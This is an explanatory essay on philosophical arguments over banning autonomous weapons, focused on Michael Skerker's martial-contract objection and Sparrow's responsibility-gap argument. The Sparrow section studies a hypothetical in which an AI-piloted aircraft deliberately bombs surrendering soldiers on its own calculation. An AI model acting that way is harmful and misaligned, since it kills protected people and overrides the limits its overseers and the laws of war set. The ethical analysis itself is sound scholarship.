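# Michael Skerker and the debate over banning autonomous weapons

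## Autonomous weapons and the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. If a pilot watches an armed drone's video feed and chooses each vehicle to hit, the drone is under remote control. If the pilot only launches it, and its software then searches the area and fires on whatever it classifies as an enemy tank, it is an autonomous weapon. This definition is close to one that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, which Dombrovszki (2021) takes as a starting point in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The department's definition also covers weapons with a human supervisor who can call off an attack, as long as the weapon can fire without the supervisor's approval. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on American and British warships, is one example. Philosophers,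 however, mostly have in mind a machine that picks human targets on a battlefield with nobody overseeing each choice.

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, before any army had them. Much of the case for a ban concerns mistakes the weapons would make. Some philosophers have asked instead whether using them would be wrong even if they made no mistakes. Michael Skerker, a professor at the US Naval Academy, and his co-authors argue that whoever sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them, because soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to beings that can bear moral duties. Two of his co-authors had earlier made a different argument without him, that it is wrong for machines to kill in war because they cannot act for moral reasons.

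### Technical and deontological objections

Many familiar objections to autonomous weapons are about bad results. The software may mistake a farmer for a guerrilla, or fail to recognize that a soldier is surrendering. An enemy may hack the weapon. Political leaders may start wars more readily when machines are at risk instead of soldiers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, use a thought experiment to separate these worries from objections of principle. They imagine an army with a just cause, which autonomous weapons would achieve with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops. An objection that still counts against the weapons in this case is called deontological, after the moral theories that sometimes forbid people to bring about the best available outcome.

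The objection that autonomous weapons may hit the wrong targets fails this test, because engineers may one day solve the problem, and until then commanders can confine the weapons to settings where there is little they could mistake for a target. The objections that the weapons could be hacked and that leaders would go to war lightly fail it too. The second of these is political rather than technical, but it still concerns results. Dombrovszki adds that it applies to any invention that gives one side a large advantage, including gunpowder.

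Skerker and colleagues admit that they draw the line between an army's goals and the moral limits on pursuing them in an unusual place. Many just war theorists treat the rule against attacking civilians as a moral limit. In their 2020 paper, Skerker and colleagues instead treat sparing civilians as one of the goals, so a robot that shoots civilians counts as a technical failure. They hold that deontological concerns count against autonomous weapons, but they decline to say whether those concerns outweigh the good the weapons might do. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the paper as a call for a ban.

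### Skerker's work and who wrote what

Skerker writes about the ethics of soldiers, police officers and spies. According to the US Naval Academy's faculty page, *Michael B. Skerker, Ph.D.*, he has also produced ethics training for Naval Special Warfare and the High Value Detainee Interrogation Group. His first book, *An Ethics of Interrogation*, came out in 2010. His most relevant book here is *The Moral Status of Combatants* (2020), which defends the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to fight and equally liable to attack, whichever side is just. His argument is contractualist, meaning that he derives the rules of war from terms that the parties could accept. He takes a similar approach to espionage, asking how the targets of intelligence gathering might waive or forfeit their rights.

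Skerker appears to have published only one paper on autonomous weapons, the 2020 paper he wrote with two co-authors. It is the only work on the subject in his publication list at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, which also includes articles on interrogation, cyberespionage, human shields and military influence operations. There is also no known talk or interview in which he discusses autonomous weapons. When he was a guest on the Naval Academy podcast Radio Stockdale, the topics were torture and irregular fighters.

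The right-reasons objection comes from a 2015 paper by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. Skerker had no part in that paper, but in 2020 he joined Purves and Jenkins in criticising the objection.

### Can anyone write moral judgment down as rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that most existing objections to autonomous weapons depended on the current state of technology, and that most applied equally to driverless cars, which many people welcome. They offered two arguments meant to avoid these defects.

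One of them concerns codifiability, that is, whether anyone could write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules. They reasoned that machines can only follow rules and that moral judgment cannot be codified, so no machine can exercise it. They spent most of their effort on the claim about moral judgment. The philosopher John McDowell had argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike people as wrong. Jonathan Dancy had gone further and denied that moral judgment needs general principles at all. Even W. D. Ross, who drew up a list of basic duties, held that when two of them conflict a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion.

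The premise about machines is the weaker one. The ethicist John Danaher pointed out in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) that a machine-learning system infers its own principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to spell them out. His reply has become stronger since, because today's AI systems learn most of what they do from examples and answer moral questions for which no programmer wrote a rule. People can dispute whether such answers amount to moral judgment, but an argument about hand-written rules no longer settles the question.

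Purves and colleagues foresaw the complaint that their own argument might rest on a false claim, and so be as shaky as the technical objections. They answered that if they were right, they were right "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher accepts the logic but thinks the premises are too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up a weapon.

A harder problem is that a machine without moral judgment might still behave better than a person who has it. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A fighter can get the facts wrong, misjudge their moral significance, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. They concede that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagines a conscientious but slow soldier who hits the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no grasp of morality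 that does so 5 percent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier merely for having sound judgment. To object to the machine anyway, Purves and colleagues need a reason why conduct that conforms to morality is not enough, and they give one in their other argument.

### The right-reasons objection

The right-reasons objection holds even if somebody does manage to codify morality, and even if the machine's choices are as good as a human being's. It has four steps:

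1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states.
3. Machines lack those mental states, so they act for no reasons at all, and therefore not for the right ones.
4. So there is a serious moral reason against leaving such decisions to machines.

Step 2 draws on two theories of action. On the theory associated with Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together lead to the act. For example, she picks up a glass because she wants a drink and believes the glass holds water. On a rival theory, which Purves and colleagues find in Christine Korsgaard and others, the person must take some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues do not need to choose between the theories, because they think a machine can neither have beliefs and desires nor take anything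 as a reason. Skerker and colleagues add that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness, which in 2020 they thought was decades away in machines, if possible at all.

One can dispute step 3. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, reports a referee's remark that machines will have reasons for what they do, though the reasons won't be human-like or easy to discover. But this remark confuses two senses of "reason". An engineer can give the reason why a weapon fired, just as she can give the reason why a bridge fell, but this doesn't establish whether the weapon took anything to be a reason for firing.

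Most of the dispute is about step 1. The authors support it with two imaginary soldiers, both fighting on the just side and both obeying the rules of war. The Racist Soldier kills enemy soldiers because he hates their race. The Sociopathic Soldier enjoys following orders and is good at it, takes no pleasure in hurting anyone, and simply does not see another person's suffering as a reason to hold back. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. The racist shows that bad reasons matter even when the conduct is correct. The sociopath brings the argument closer to machines, because his fault is that moral reasons are missing. (Madock describes him as killing indiscriminately, which misses the point of the case: he respects the distinction between soldiers and civilians.)

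Armies already enlist some sociopaths without knowing it, which might suggest that the practice is tolerable. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing a few such recruits differs from adopting a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of them, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be a policy. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle why sociopathic soldiers make us uneasy. A man who feels nothing when he kills is alarming partly because of what he might do if his orders became criminal or the rules didn't cover his situation. Purves and colleagues stipulate that he behaves well, but readers may still be reacting to a fear that he won't, and better engineering could remove that fear in the case of machines.

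### Augustine, Aquinas and the chain of command

The demand for right motives is much older than the debate about robots. Purves and colleagues trace it to Augustine, who wrote to the Roman general Boniface about the spirit in which a soldier should fight. Thomas Aquinas later quoted Augustine with approval, and the modern scholar Gregory Reichberg reads Aquinas as concerned chiefly with "the inner dispositions that should guide our conduct in war". Just war theory, which descends from these writers, still includes right intention among its conditions for going to war.

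Dombrovszki objects that this condition applies to the politicians and military leaders who start a war, and that the traditional theory does not extend it to every soldier in every act. In an army, commanders carry the responsibility. It may be enough for them to give their orders with the right intention. If so, the machine's lack of motives matters no more than a rifle's.

Purves and colleagues had considered a version of this. They note that a police officer's intentions affect how people judge her actions, even though she acts in an official role. They also borrow an example in which giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The motive helps determine what kind of act it is. Both examples make it plausible that motives matter below the level of presidents and generals, but they are less useful for judging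 an act with no motive. If a delivery robot brought Mary the flowers, its part would be neither generous nor spiteful, and nobody would think it had done something wrong.

### Driverless cars, landmines and a war without people

A driverless car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall also makes a life-and-death decision without acting for reasons. The authors wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also apply to such cars. They argued that the two differ because people build driverless cars to make traffic safer, and because the cars would make lethal choices only rarely, whereas autonomous weapons would make them routinely.

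Dombrovszki finds neither ground convincing. He argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so the comparison should include only accidental civilian deaths, where the gap between weapons and cars is small. As for purpose, he argues that a weapon in a just war also protects innocent people. His point about purpose is good, but his way of counting assumes what is in dispute. According to the right-reasons objection, killing a legitimate target also requires the right reasons, so those deaths should be counted too.

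The authors wrote that if the distinction fails, they can accept that their argument also applies to driverless cars, since any machine that makes such decisions should have to meet a high bar, and perhaps none could. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of what they set out to find.

Purves and colleagues accept a similar consequence about landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would select its targets, and would do so without the right reasons, so their objection applies only to the second kind. They think the objection always counts against using such a weapon but can be outweighed, and sparing civilians is a strong reason on the other side. They therefore do not infer that armies should keep ordinary mines. Similarly, they allow that armies might be justified in using autonomous weapons that behaved much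 better than human soldiers.

This modesty protects them from Madock's own criticism. He imagines two states that agree to fight only with machines, in a zone empty of civilians, and to accept the result as if it were a duel between champions, so nobody dies. He argues that such a war must be permissible, yet the right-reasons objection would still condemn it, so the objection must target the wrong feature of war. But the authors require right reasons of those who make life-and-death decisions, and no machine in this war makes one. Even if one did, the objection would give only a reason against using the machines, which other reasons could outweigh, and not a prohibition. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a four-page reply in *Res Publica*, also rejects the argument as unsound.

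### No right reasons, but no wrong ones either

Purves and Jenkins themselves, writing later with Skerker, made the most damaging criticism of the objection. They say it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for wrong ones such as hatred, revenge or boredom. How much this matters depends partly on why human soldiers kill. If most of them act from evil motives, they argue, then wanting to keep wrong reasons out of war would be a reason to favor replacing them with machines.

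Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that most soldiers are wicked. He argues that ordinary troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, so a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable. As far as reasons for acting go, human troops would be preferable only if they were ideal soldiers, and the aim of preserving human life might outweigh even that preference.

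A defender of the 2015 paper can answer that morality requires acting for good reasons, not just avoiding bad ones. A decent soldier meets that standard and a machine never does. The paper's main support for this is the Sociopathic Soldier, who has no malice but still seems unfit to fight. But the argument relies heavily on this case, which compares the machine with a man who lacks something he ought to have. Human beings look worse when the machine is compared with actual armies. An objection based on soldiers' motives for firing will always be open to evidence that many of them fire for bad reasons, so Skerker, Purves and Jenkins shifted their own argument from the killer's motives to the capacities a killer must have.

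## Skerker's argument that soldiers cede rights only to other moral agents

Killing a stranger is normally murder, yet soldiers may kill enemy soldiers in war. Skerker and colleagues think the explanation for this permission also determines who can have it. They argue that soldiers on each side cede a right to soldiers on the other, and that nobody can cede such a right to a machine.

### How soldiers come to cede a right

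A claim-right is a right that others treat you, or not treat you, in a certain way. A liberty-right is a permission to do something without wronging anyone. When you cede a claim-right to someone, that person gains a liberty-right.

Skerker and his co-authors use the police as an example. Ordinarily you have a claim-right that nobody seize you in the street and lock you in a room. If everyone insisted on this right against the police, officers could not arrest anyone, and victims of crime would go unprotected. People owe it to one another to help protect each other's rights, and in a just state they do so partly by supporting the institutions that protect those rights. They pay taxes, obey the rules and cede certain claim-rights to the police. An officer who arrests a suspect with due process therefore doesn't wrong him. This permission covers only officers who follow the norms of their profession,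 so a brutal or corrupt officer still wrongs the suspect.

This duty extends across borders, which is why a foreign police officer doesn't wrong a tourist by giving her orders. Skerker and his colleagues apply it to armies. A foreign army also protects people, but if enemy soldiers kept their full right against attack, it would wrong them by fighting. So soldiers cede that right to enemies who obey the rules of war and serve a basically just state, meaning one that largely respects its inhabitants' rights and enforces the law fairly. Their enemies do the same for them. Skerker and his colleagues call this arrangement the martial contract.

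By enlisting, a volunteer takes on a role whose terms benefit soldiers on both sides, though nobody signs an agreement to those terms. For instance, the rule of military necessity lets soldiers attack the enemies they must attack to take an objective, and protects them from gratuitous violence. Skerker and his co-authors describe soldiers as ceding a right rather than waiving it, because a soldier who waived his right to life would let anyone kill him. A civilian who shoots a soldier for no good reason still wrongs him, and so does an enemy soldier who kills him wantonly or with needless suffering. The case against autonomous weapons depends on these limits on who may kill a soldier and how.

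Both sides cede the right on the same terms, which establishes the moral equality of combatants. Skerker and his co-authors do not limit the permission to soldiers whose cause is just, because no international body with enforcement powers can say which side that is. Political leaders have to judge for themselves, and soldiers on each side have the same duty to protect their own state.

Only some of the three authors hold this doctrine. They also leave aside the more complicated argument for why conscripts must accept the same terms. This is a large omission because many armies rely on conscripts.

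### What a duty-bearer must be able to do

A liberty-right is a permission, and only someone who can have duties can have permissions. A landslide, for example, cannot be permitted or forbidden to bury a village. Skerker and colleagues therefore ask what someone needs in order to have duties, and their answer has two parts.

A duty-bearer must have the capacity for moral responsibility. This means she can act voluntarily and intentionally, is physically free to act or hold back, and has a basic understanding of how her actions affect people and things. She can also form particular intentions in response to reasons and carry them out. Very young children and people under hypnosis typically lack some of these abilities.

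She must also be morally mature, meaning that she can largely control her impulses, has morally significant interests of her own, and appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her interests and other people's. She can judge when duty requires her to hold back. She can also consider whether to use a right when nothing forbids it, as a landlord does when she delays evicting a tenant who fell behind on rent because of a serious illness. A little boy who refrains from hitting his brother for fear of punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature.

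A toaster obviously fails this test, but the authors think that doesn't settle the question, because a future weapon might be much more like a person than like a toaster. They therefore imagine a weapon that recognizes combatants, notices signs of surrender, obeys the laws of war and generally behaves as a morally responsible agent would.

They still deny that the machine would be a duty-bearer. It could follow moral rules, but it couldn't understand them as moral rules, different in kind from the rules for matching shirts and ties. To do that, it would have to appreciate what a human life is worth, and the authors think people learn this from two experiences that no machine will have. One is being mortal. A person comes to feel, and not just to know, that she will die as her grandparents did, and because her own life matters to her, she understands how much other people's lives matter to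 them. The other is having projects. She chooses some pursuits over others, works at them and suffers when they fail, and with a moment's thought she realizes that other people's lives are as complex as hers. A machine can log everything it does, but in the authors' view it cannot fear death or savor life. They consider it worse placed to appreciate the worth of a life than a sociopath, who at least values his own.

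This is a plausible account of how human beings come to value one another, but it doesn't show that there is no other way. An immortal being could presumably learn that human lives matter by watching people lose them. Feeling of some kind seems harder to do without, and the authors admit that their view rests partly on doubt that an autonomous weapon could feel anything. Their remark that teenagers behave recklessly because they think they are invincible is also awkward, since armies recruit at eighteen. To keep young soldiers within the contract, the authors have to say that these recruits have the capacity to grasp their own mortality even if they haven't yet grasped it.

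### From the machine to the commander

The commander who uses the weapon commits the wrong, since the weapon itself has no duties to breach. Enemy soldiers have ceded to him their right not to be targeted, and he may not pass the resulting permission to something that cannot hold it. Skerker and his coauthors compare him to an accountant, who may read a client's financial documents but may not send them to another firm, and to an executive, who cannot hand over his negotiating authority to his seven-year-old daughter. A wounded volunteer has no good reason to resent an enemy soldier who followed the rules in shooting him, but he can reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to shoot him.

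Skerker and colleagues use two examples to show where they draw the line. In the first, a missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills and may feel very little when he fires. But he decides whom to target and can grasp that their lives matter to them as his does to him, so he has permission to kill them. In the second, a commander releases a pack of dogs that are trained to attack only enemy soldiers and never make a mistake. Skerker and colleagues hold that the commander wrongs those soldiers, because the dogs pick out the victims and cannot understand what they are doing. On this view, using an autonomous weapon wrongs soldiers in the same way, however accurate the weapon is.

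In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves called the supposed moral distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. In 2020, writing with Skerker, they found a difference in who does the targeting.

The authors apply the same reasoning to civilians who die as a side effect of an attack. They think civilians cede some protection to foreign soldiers, but only to those who weigh civilian deaths with appropriate reluctance. If a person and a machine made the same calculation, accepted the same number of deaths and attacked in the same way, the authors would still consider their actions different.

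### The capacity to act for moral reasons

This argument revises the right-reasons objection to avoid the reply that human soldiers often kill for bad reasons. Skerker and colleagues now require only that a soldier be able to act for moral reasons. The Racist Soldier of the 2015 paper kills out of hatred, but he could act for moral reasons, so he remains a party to the contract. A machine lacks that ability, so it never becomes a party to it.

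A soldier dies whether he is shot by a machine or by a human firing out of habit in the same circumstances, so it may seem strange that the human's unused capacity should matter to the victim. The authors' best answer is that being a party to an arrangement depends on a person's standing, not on how well he performs. For example, a child who follows politics closely still has no vote, even though citizens who vote carelessly do.

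Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, starts from the opposite standard. He holds that in a just war a weapon shows basic respect for human dignity if its attacks are militarily necessary and it distinguishes combatants from civilians, doesn't target civilians, and minimizes incidental harm to them. It only has to behave as a responsible combatant would. Kahn imagines an officer who must capture a position and can send either soldiers likely to attack civilians or machines that very reliably tell civilians from combatants. He argues that the officer should send the machines, even if doing so expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers, because protecting civilians is more urgent than avoiding contempt.

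Kahn doesn't discuss the martial contract, and his ranking doesn't fit it well. If Skerker and colleagues are right, the enemy soldiers suffer much more than contempt, because the officer has them killed without the permission that would make killing them acceptable. Kahn's example still has force because it raises the question of how much weight the soldiers' rights should have. An officer who refused to use the machines would have to explain to the civilians why those rights came first, and he wouldn't find a reason in the 2020 argument.

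### Is the weapon only a tool?

No philosopher appears to have published a full reply to the 2020 paper, so the main objections come from work on related arguments and from the paper itself. The most important objection is that an autonomous weapon is only a tool. If so, the commander does the targeting, which he is permitted to do, and he wrongs nobody.

Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers made. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, presents the point as a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility for what it does and has rights or interests. If it isn't, its "decisions" belong to the people who made and used it. In a shorter version for general readers, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*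 (2017), he compares the software to an office building full of workers following a procedure, and sees no moral difference between the two.

Skerker and colleagues answer Robillard in a footnote. They say that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an enemy could target a retired engineer because of an aircraft he helped design thirty years earlier. This is a good reason to leave engineers out of the contract, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the commander is a user and Robillard can say that the decision to kill is the commander's.

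Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for what follows. Skerker and colleagues can agree, since they blame the commander too. Identifying who is responsible therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about whether the killing is permissible or wrongful.

An anonymous referee put the difficulty more sharply, arguing that the objection to using an autonomous weapon fails whether or not the weapon can follow the moral rules of war. If it can't, it clearly isn't an agent and is just the means by which the commander kills. If it can, it must be able to appreciate the value of human life, for instance in judging whether the expected civilian deaths are proportionate. That would make it a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it.

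The authors reject the claim that a weapon that behaves well must be a moral agent. They return to the 2015 paper's distinction between factual, practical and moral mistakes. A machine that sees better and reacts faster than human soldiers would make fewer factual and practical mistakes, so it could break the rules less often than they do even if it had no moral judgment.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weapon does the targeting, since one would also want better eyesight and faster reactions in a tool. The argument of Skerker and colleagues requires things that can choose their victims without being moral agents, and the dogs seem to be an example. However, if a man sets his dogs on an intruder, we say that he attacked the intruder, much as if he had used a stick. A gunner who shells a trench likewise attacks the people he kills, even though nobody picks them out individually.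 It is hard to see why he would stop being their attacker if a machine picked them out within limits he had set. Skerker and colleagues say that the weapon's agency has an "intermediate status" that prevents the commander from counting as the one who targets. The weakest point in their argument is that they never explain how much selecting a machine must do to acquire this status.

On the other half of the dilemma, they concede that a weapon too crude to follow the rules of war doesn't do the killing, so the commander who launches it doesn't break the martial contract. This concession matters for any treaty. It also means, oddly, that the objection applies to a commander who uses a machine that never mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but not to one who uses a crude homing weapon. The crude weapon may be worse in other ways, above all for civilians, but those are technical objections, which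 they had set aside.

### Sociopaths, children and the critics of moral equality

Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of children, of mental patients with violent hallucinations or of sociopaths who enjoy killing would wrong its enemies just as the dogs would. If they are right about sociopaths, even a lone sociopath in an ordinary regiment has no permission to fight, however carefully he obeys the rules. He wrongs his enemies when he does, though they and his officers may never find out. Skerker and colleagues can accept this uncomfortable result because it doesn't extend to ordinary soldiers, since even an experienced soldier who no longer feels much when he kills still has the capacity to feel.

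Child soldiers are a hard case for Skerker's argument. On his account, soldiers cede their right against attack because they have a duty to support just institutions. A twelve-year-old with a rifle is too young to have that duty, so he cedes nothing and keeps his full right. Yet most people think that a soldier may shoot him if he is about to kill someone and there is no other way to stop him. If they are right, killing in war can be permissible even when the person killed has ceded nothing. The permission to stop a deadly threat doesn't come from a contract, and it isn't obvious why a commander couldn't use a machine to act on it.

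Critics of the moral equality of combatants, a doctrine whose best-known modern defender is Michael Walzer, start from a similar idea. Jeff McMahan, the most influential of them, argues that people become liable to attack through their own responsibility for a wrongful threat. A soldier who unjustly invades another country loses his right not to be attacked, while a soldier who defends it keeps his. This view would undermine most of the 2020 objection, because killing the invader wouldn't violate his rights and killing the defender would, whether the attacker was a machine or a human soldier. The objection could survive only if people who lose the right lose it only against human attackers, and McMahan's theory gives no evident reason for that limit.

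Barry and Christie argue in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers on opposite sides sometimes, but not always, have equal moral status. If they are right, the martial contract could hold in some wars at most. In *The Moral Status of Combatants*, Skerker answers critics of moral equality and then defends it himself. The 2020 paper only sketches that defense, so anyone who relies on the paper's objection has to accept much more than it establishes.

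### Explaining an aversion and justifying it

Skerker and colleagues say they can proceed without proving the doctrine of moral equality. They want to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they suspect the feeling comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand the soldier's profession. People who believe in moral equality would have this feeling whether or not the doctrine is true. One of them has spent his career working with the US military, and in his experience service members overwhelmingly accept the doctrine for conventional enemies.

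But explaining a feeling is different from justifying it. If people recoil from autonomous weapons because they believe a false doctrine, they have reason to distrust their reaction. Skerker and his co-authors also object that killing a soldier with an autonomous weapon violates his rights, and this objection succeeds only if the doctrine is true.

The explanation has gaps. A terrorist has no permission to kill a soldier either, yet the authors think people react very differently to the prospect of being killed by a robot. They try to account for the difference by adding that a robot cannot appreciate the value of a life. One of the three says he doesn't share the special aversion to robots. A survey could test the explanation, since people who reject the moral equality of combatants should be less disturbed by autonomous weapons than people who accept it.

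### What progress in AI changes

AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, and some now refuse harmful requests. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel expects that complex autonomous weapons will also be able to refuse commands. A weapon that declined to fire on a surrendering soldier would look much like a conscientious soldier, but such behavior wouldn't refute Skerker and colleagues, who already grant that a machine might behave perfectly. They would have to reconsider if there were evidence that a machine had feelings, interests of its own or moral status.

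Some writers think such evidence will never come or wouldn't matter. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, repeats his dilemma and says he believes no AI program will ever be conscious. *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* argues for a categorical ban on grounds similar to Skerker's. It holds that machines lack the symmetry with human combatants that the laws of war require, and its author's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that no advance in AI could supply it. Skerker and colleagues leave more room for change, because their objection depends on what a machine can understand and feel.

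If a machine came to value its own life and to recognize the same value in others, soldiers might be able to cede their rights to it, and the objection would no longer apply. The other side of Robillard's dilemma would then matter, because such a machine could also have rights or interests, and making it fight wars for human beings might be seriously wrong.

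## Sparrow on responsibility and respect, and Asaro on human judgment

In 2007 Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. He answered that nobody is, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong. He also argued that an army would gain little by building machines able to value their own lives, because it would then owe them the concern it owes its soldiers. In 2016 he added that killing people with autonomous weapons is disrespectful. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins criticise his arguments about responsibility and respect, but also claim that their own account explains what is right in them.

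### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the sight of the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

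The programmers might be guilty if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it will come to do things the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow argues that blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

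Armies usually hold the commanding officer responsible. When an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the barrage answers for it, and Sparrow thinks the same applies to homing missiles. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish him for its choice.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could confine it, withhold any wages it earned, or scrap it, but Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He believes no machine will ever meet this condition.

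This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused deaths and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible, and thinks anti-personnel mines share this fault. He argues that soldiers owe it to their enemies that someone should answer for each death, and that otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". He thinks the dead man's family are also entitled to know who killed him and why. A government could declare the commanding officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would avoid an injustice to the enemy only by treating the officer unjustly.

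Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't always help. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, he has made the decision, but he relied on the computer's incorrect identification.

The comparison with parents is weak, because parents escape blame when their grown children can answer for themselves, and Sparrow denies that a machine can. His comparison with child soldiers is better. A child with a rifle makes his own choices, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he is too young to answer for what he does. Sparrow expects that autonomous weapons will also act outside anyone's full control and be unable to answer for what they do. He adds that the problem isn't unreliability, since a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped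 from a great height.

Yet most people would blame the warlord who armed the children for the deaths they cause. His lack of control over each shot is hardly an excuse, since he chose to send out killers he couldn't control. The same seems true of an officer who launches an unpredictable machine. Blaming him may be unfair if he had good reason to think the machine was safe, but that is also true of an officer whose shells turn out to be defective.

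### Weapons that make no mistakes

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave a different reply, which Skerker and colleagues repeat. If a weapon never makes a mistake, it is hard to see why it matters that nobody would be accountable if it did. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats it as certain that military robots will sometimes err. That is surely right about any real weapon, but basing the responsibility gap on errors makes it a technical objection, which weakens as errors become rarer.

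Sparrow's better answer is that someone must be responsible for every death, including lawful ones. The family of a soldier killed in a fair fight also want to know who killed him. But when the death is lawful, Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander mostly disappears. He worried that the commander might go to prison for a choice he didn't make. If the machine kills only people the commander meant it to kill, there is no crime to punish, and he can take responsibility for the deaths without injustice. A flawless weapon would therefore leave little or no responsibility gap.

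Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016, arguing that what matters most is whether a weapon distributes the risk of death fairly. They think some autonomous weapons would, and infer that governments have a duty to regulate how manufacturers design and build these weapons. Their argument doesn't assume a flawless weapon. They also avoid arguing that machines are acceptable whenever they save lives overall, because just war theory doesn't allow benefits to some people to cancel wrongs to others.

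Societies already think about other dangerous machines this way. When a carefully built and inspected train crashes because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, the passengers' families deserve an explanation and compensation, but the lack of a culprit doesn't show that running trains was wrong. War is a harder case, because the civilians an army endangers are often foreigners who gain nothing from its new weapons. If risk must be distributed fairly, an army presumably may not protect its own troops with machines that put those civilians in more danger. Simpson and Müller's reply also deals better with malfunctions than with Sparrow's own example, in which the machine works as built and chooses to kill surrendering men.

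Jenkins and Purves even suggest, in a note to *Robots and Respect*, that the responsibility gap might count in favor of the machines. They cite Robillard and Strawser's argument that societies exploit soldiers by placing moral responsibility on people in a vulnerable position. If machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would have to bear that responsibility. But this would not help the enemy's family, and Sparrow's argument starts from their claim to an answer.

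### Killing as a relation between persons

Sparrow's 2016 argument applies even when the machine kills only enemy soldiers. It draws on "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever one person deliberately does to another, even in war, "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". An army may therefore attack enemy soldiers as soldiers, but it may not get at them by attacking the ordinary lives of their countrymen, or use cruel weapons, which attack the man rather than the soldier.

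Sparrow infers that killing in war requires a relation between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges whatever makes the target a legitimate one. A machine that isn't a moral agent can't acknowledge anything about the person it targets, so in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

Jenkins and Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* that using accepted weapons is no more respectful than using autonomous ones. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a distant building usually doesn't know whom she will kill. Someone who lays a mine can't know, because it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If they can respect their victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Jenkins and Purves added that when autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, using them is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand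 it.

Sparrow had anticipated much of this. He allowed that the machine might be only a tool, so that the relation would hold between the victim and the officer who launched it. In that case, he argued, the officer shows disrespect by choosing to kill this way. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cited a survey showing widespread hostility to killer robots. He compared using them to mutilating corpses, which is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though the dead feel nothing.

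In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defended the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He rejected two common explanations of what makes them evil. The first is that they can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an army can lay anti-personnel mines in a marked field and fence civilians out. The second is that they cause excessive suffering, but so do many weapons that armies accept. For Sparrow, a weapon can also be evil because it fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people it kills. He doesn't think this settles every case, but he writes in a note that using such a weapon is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives.

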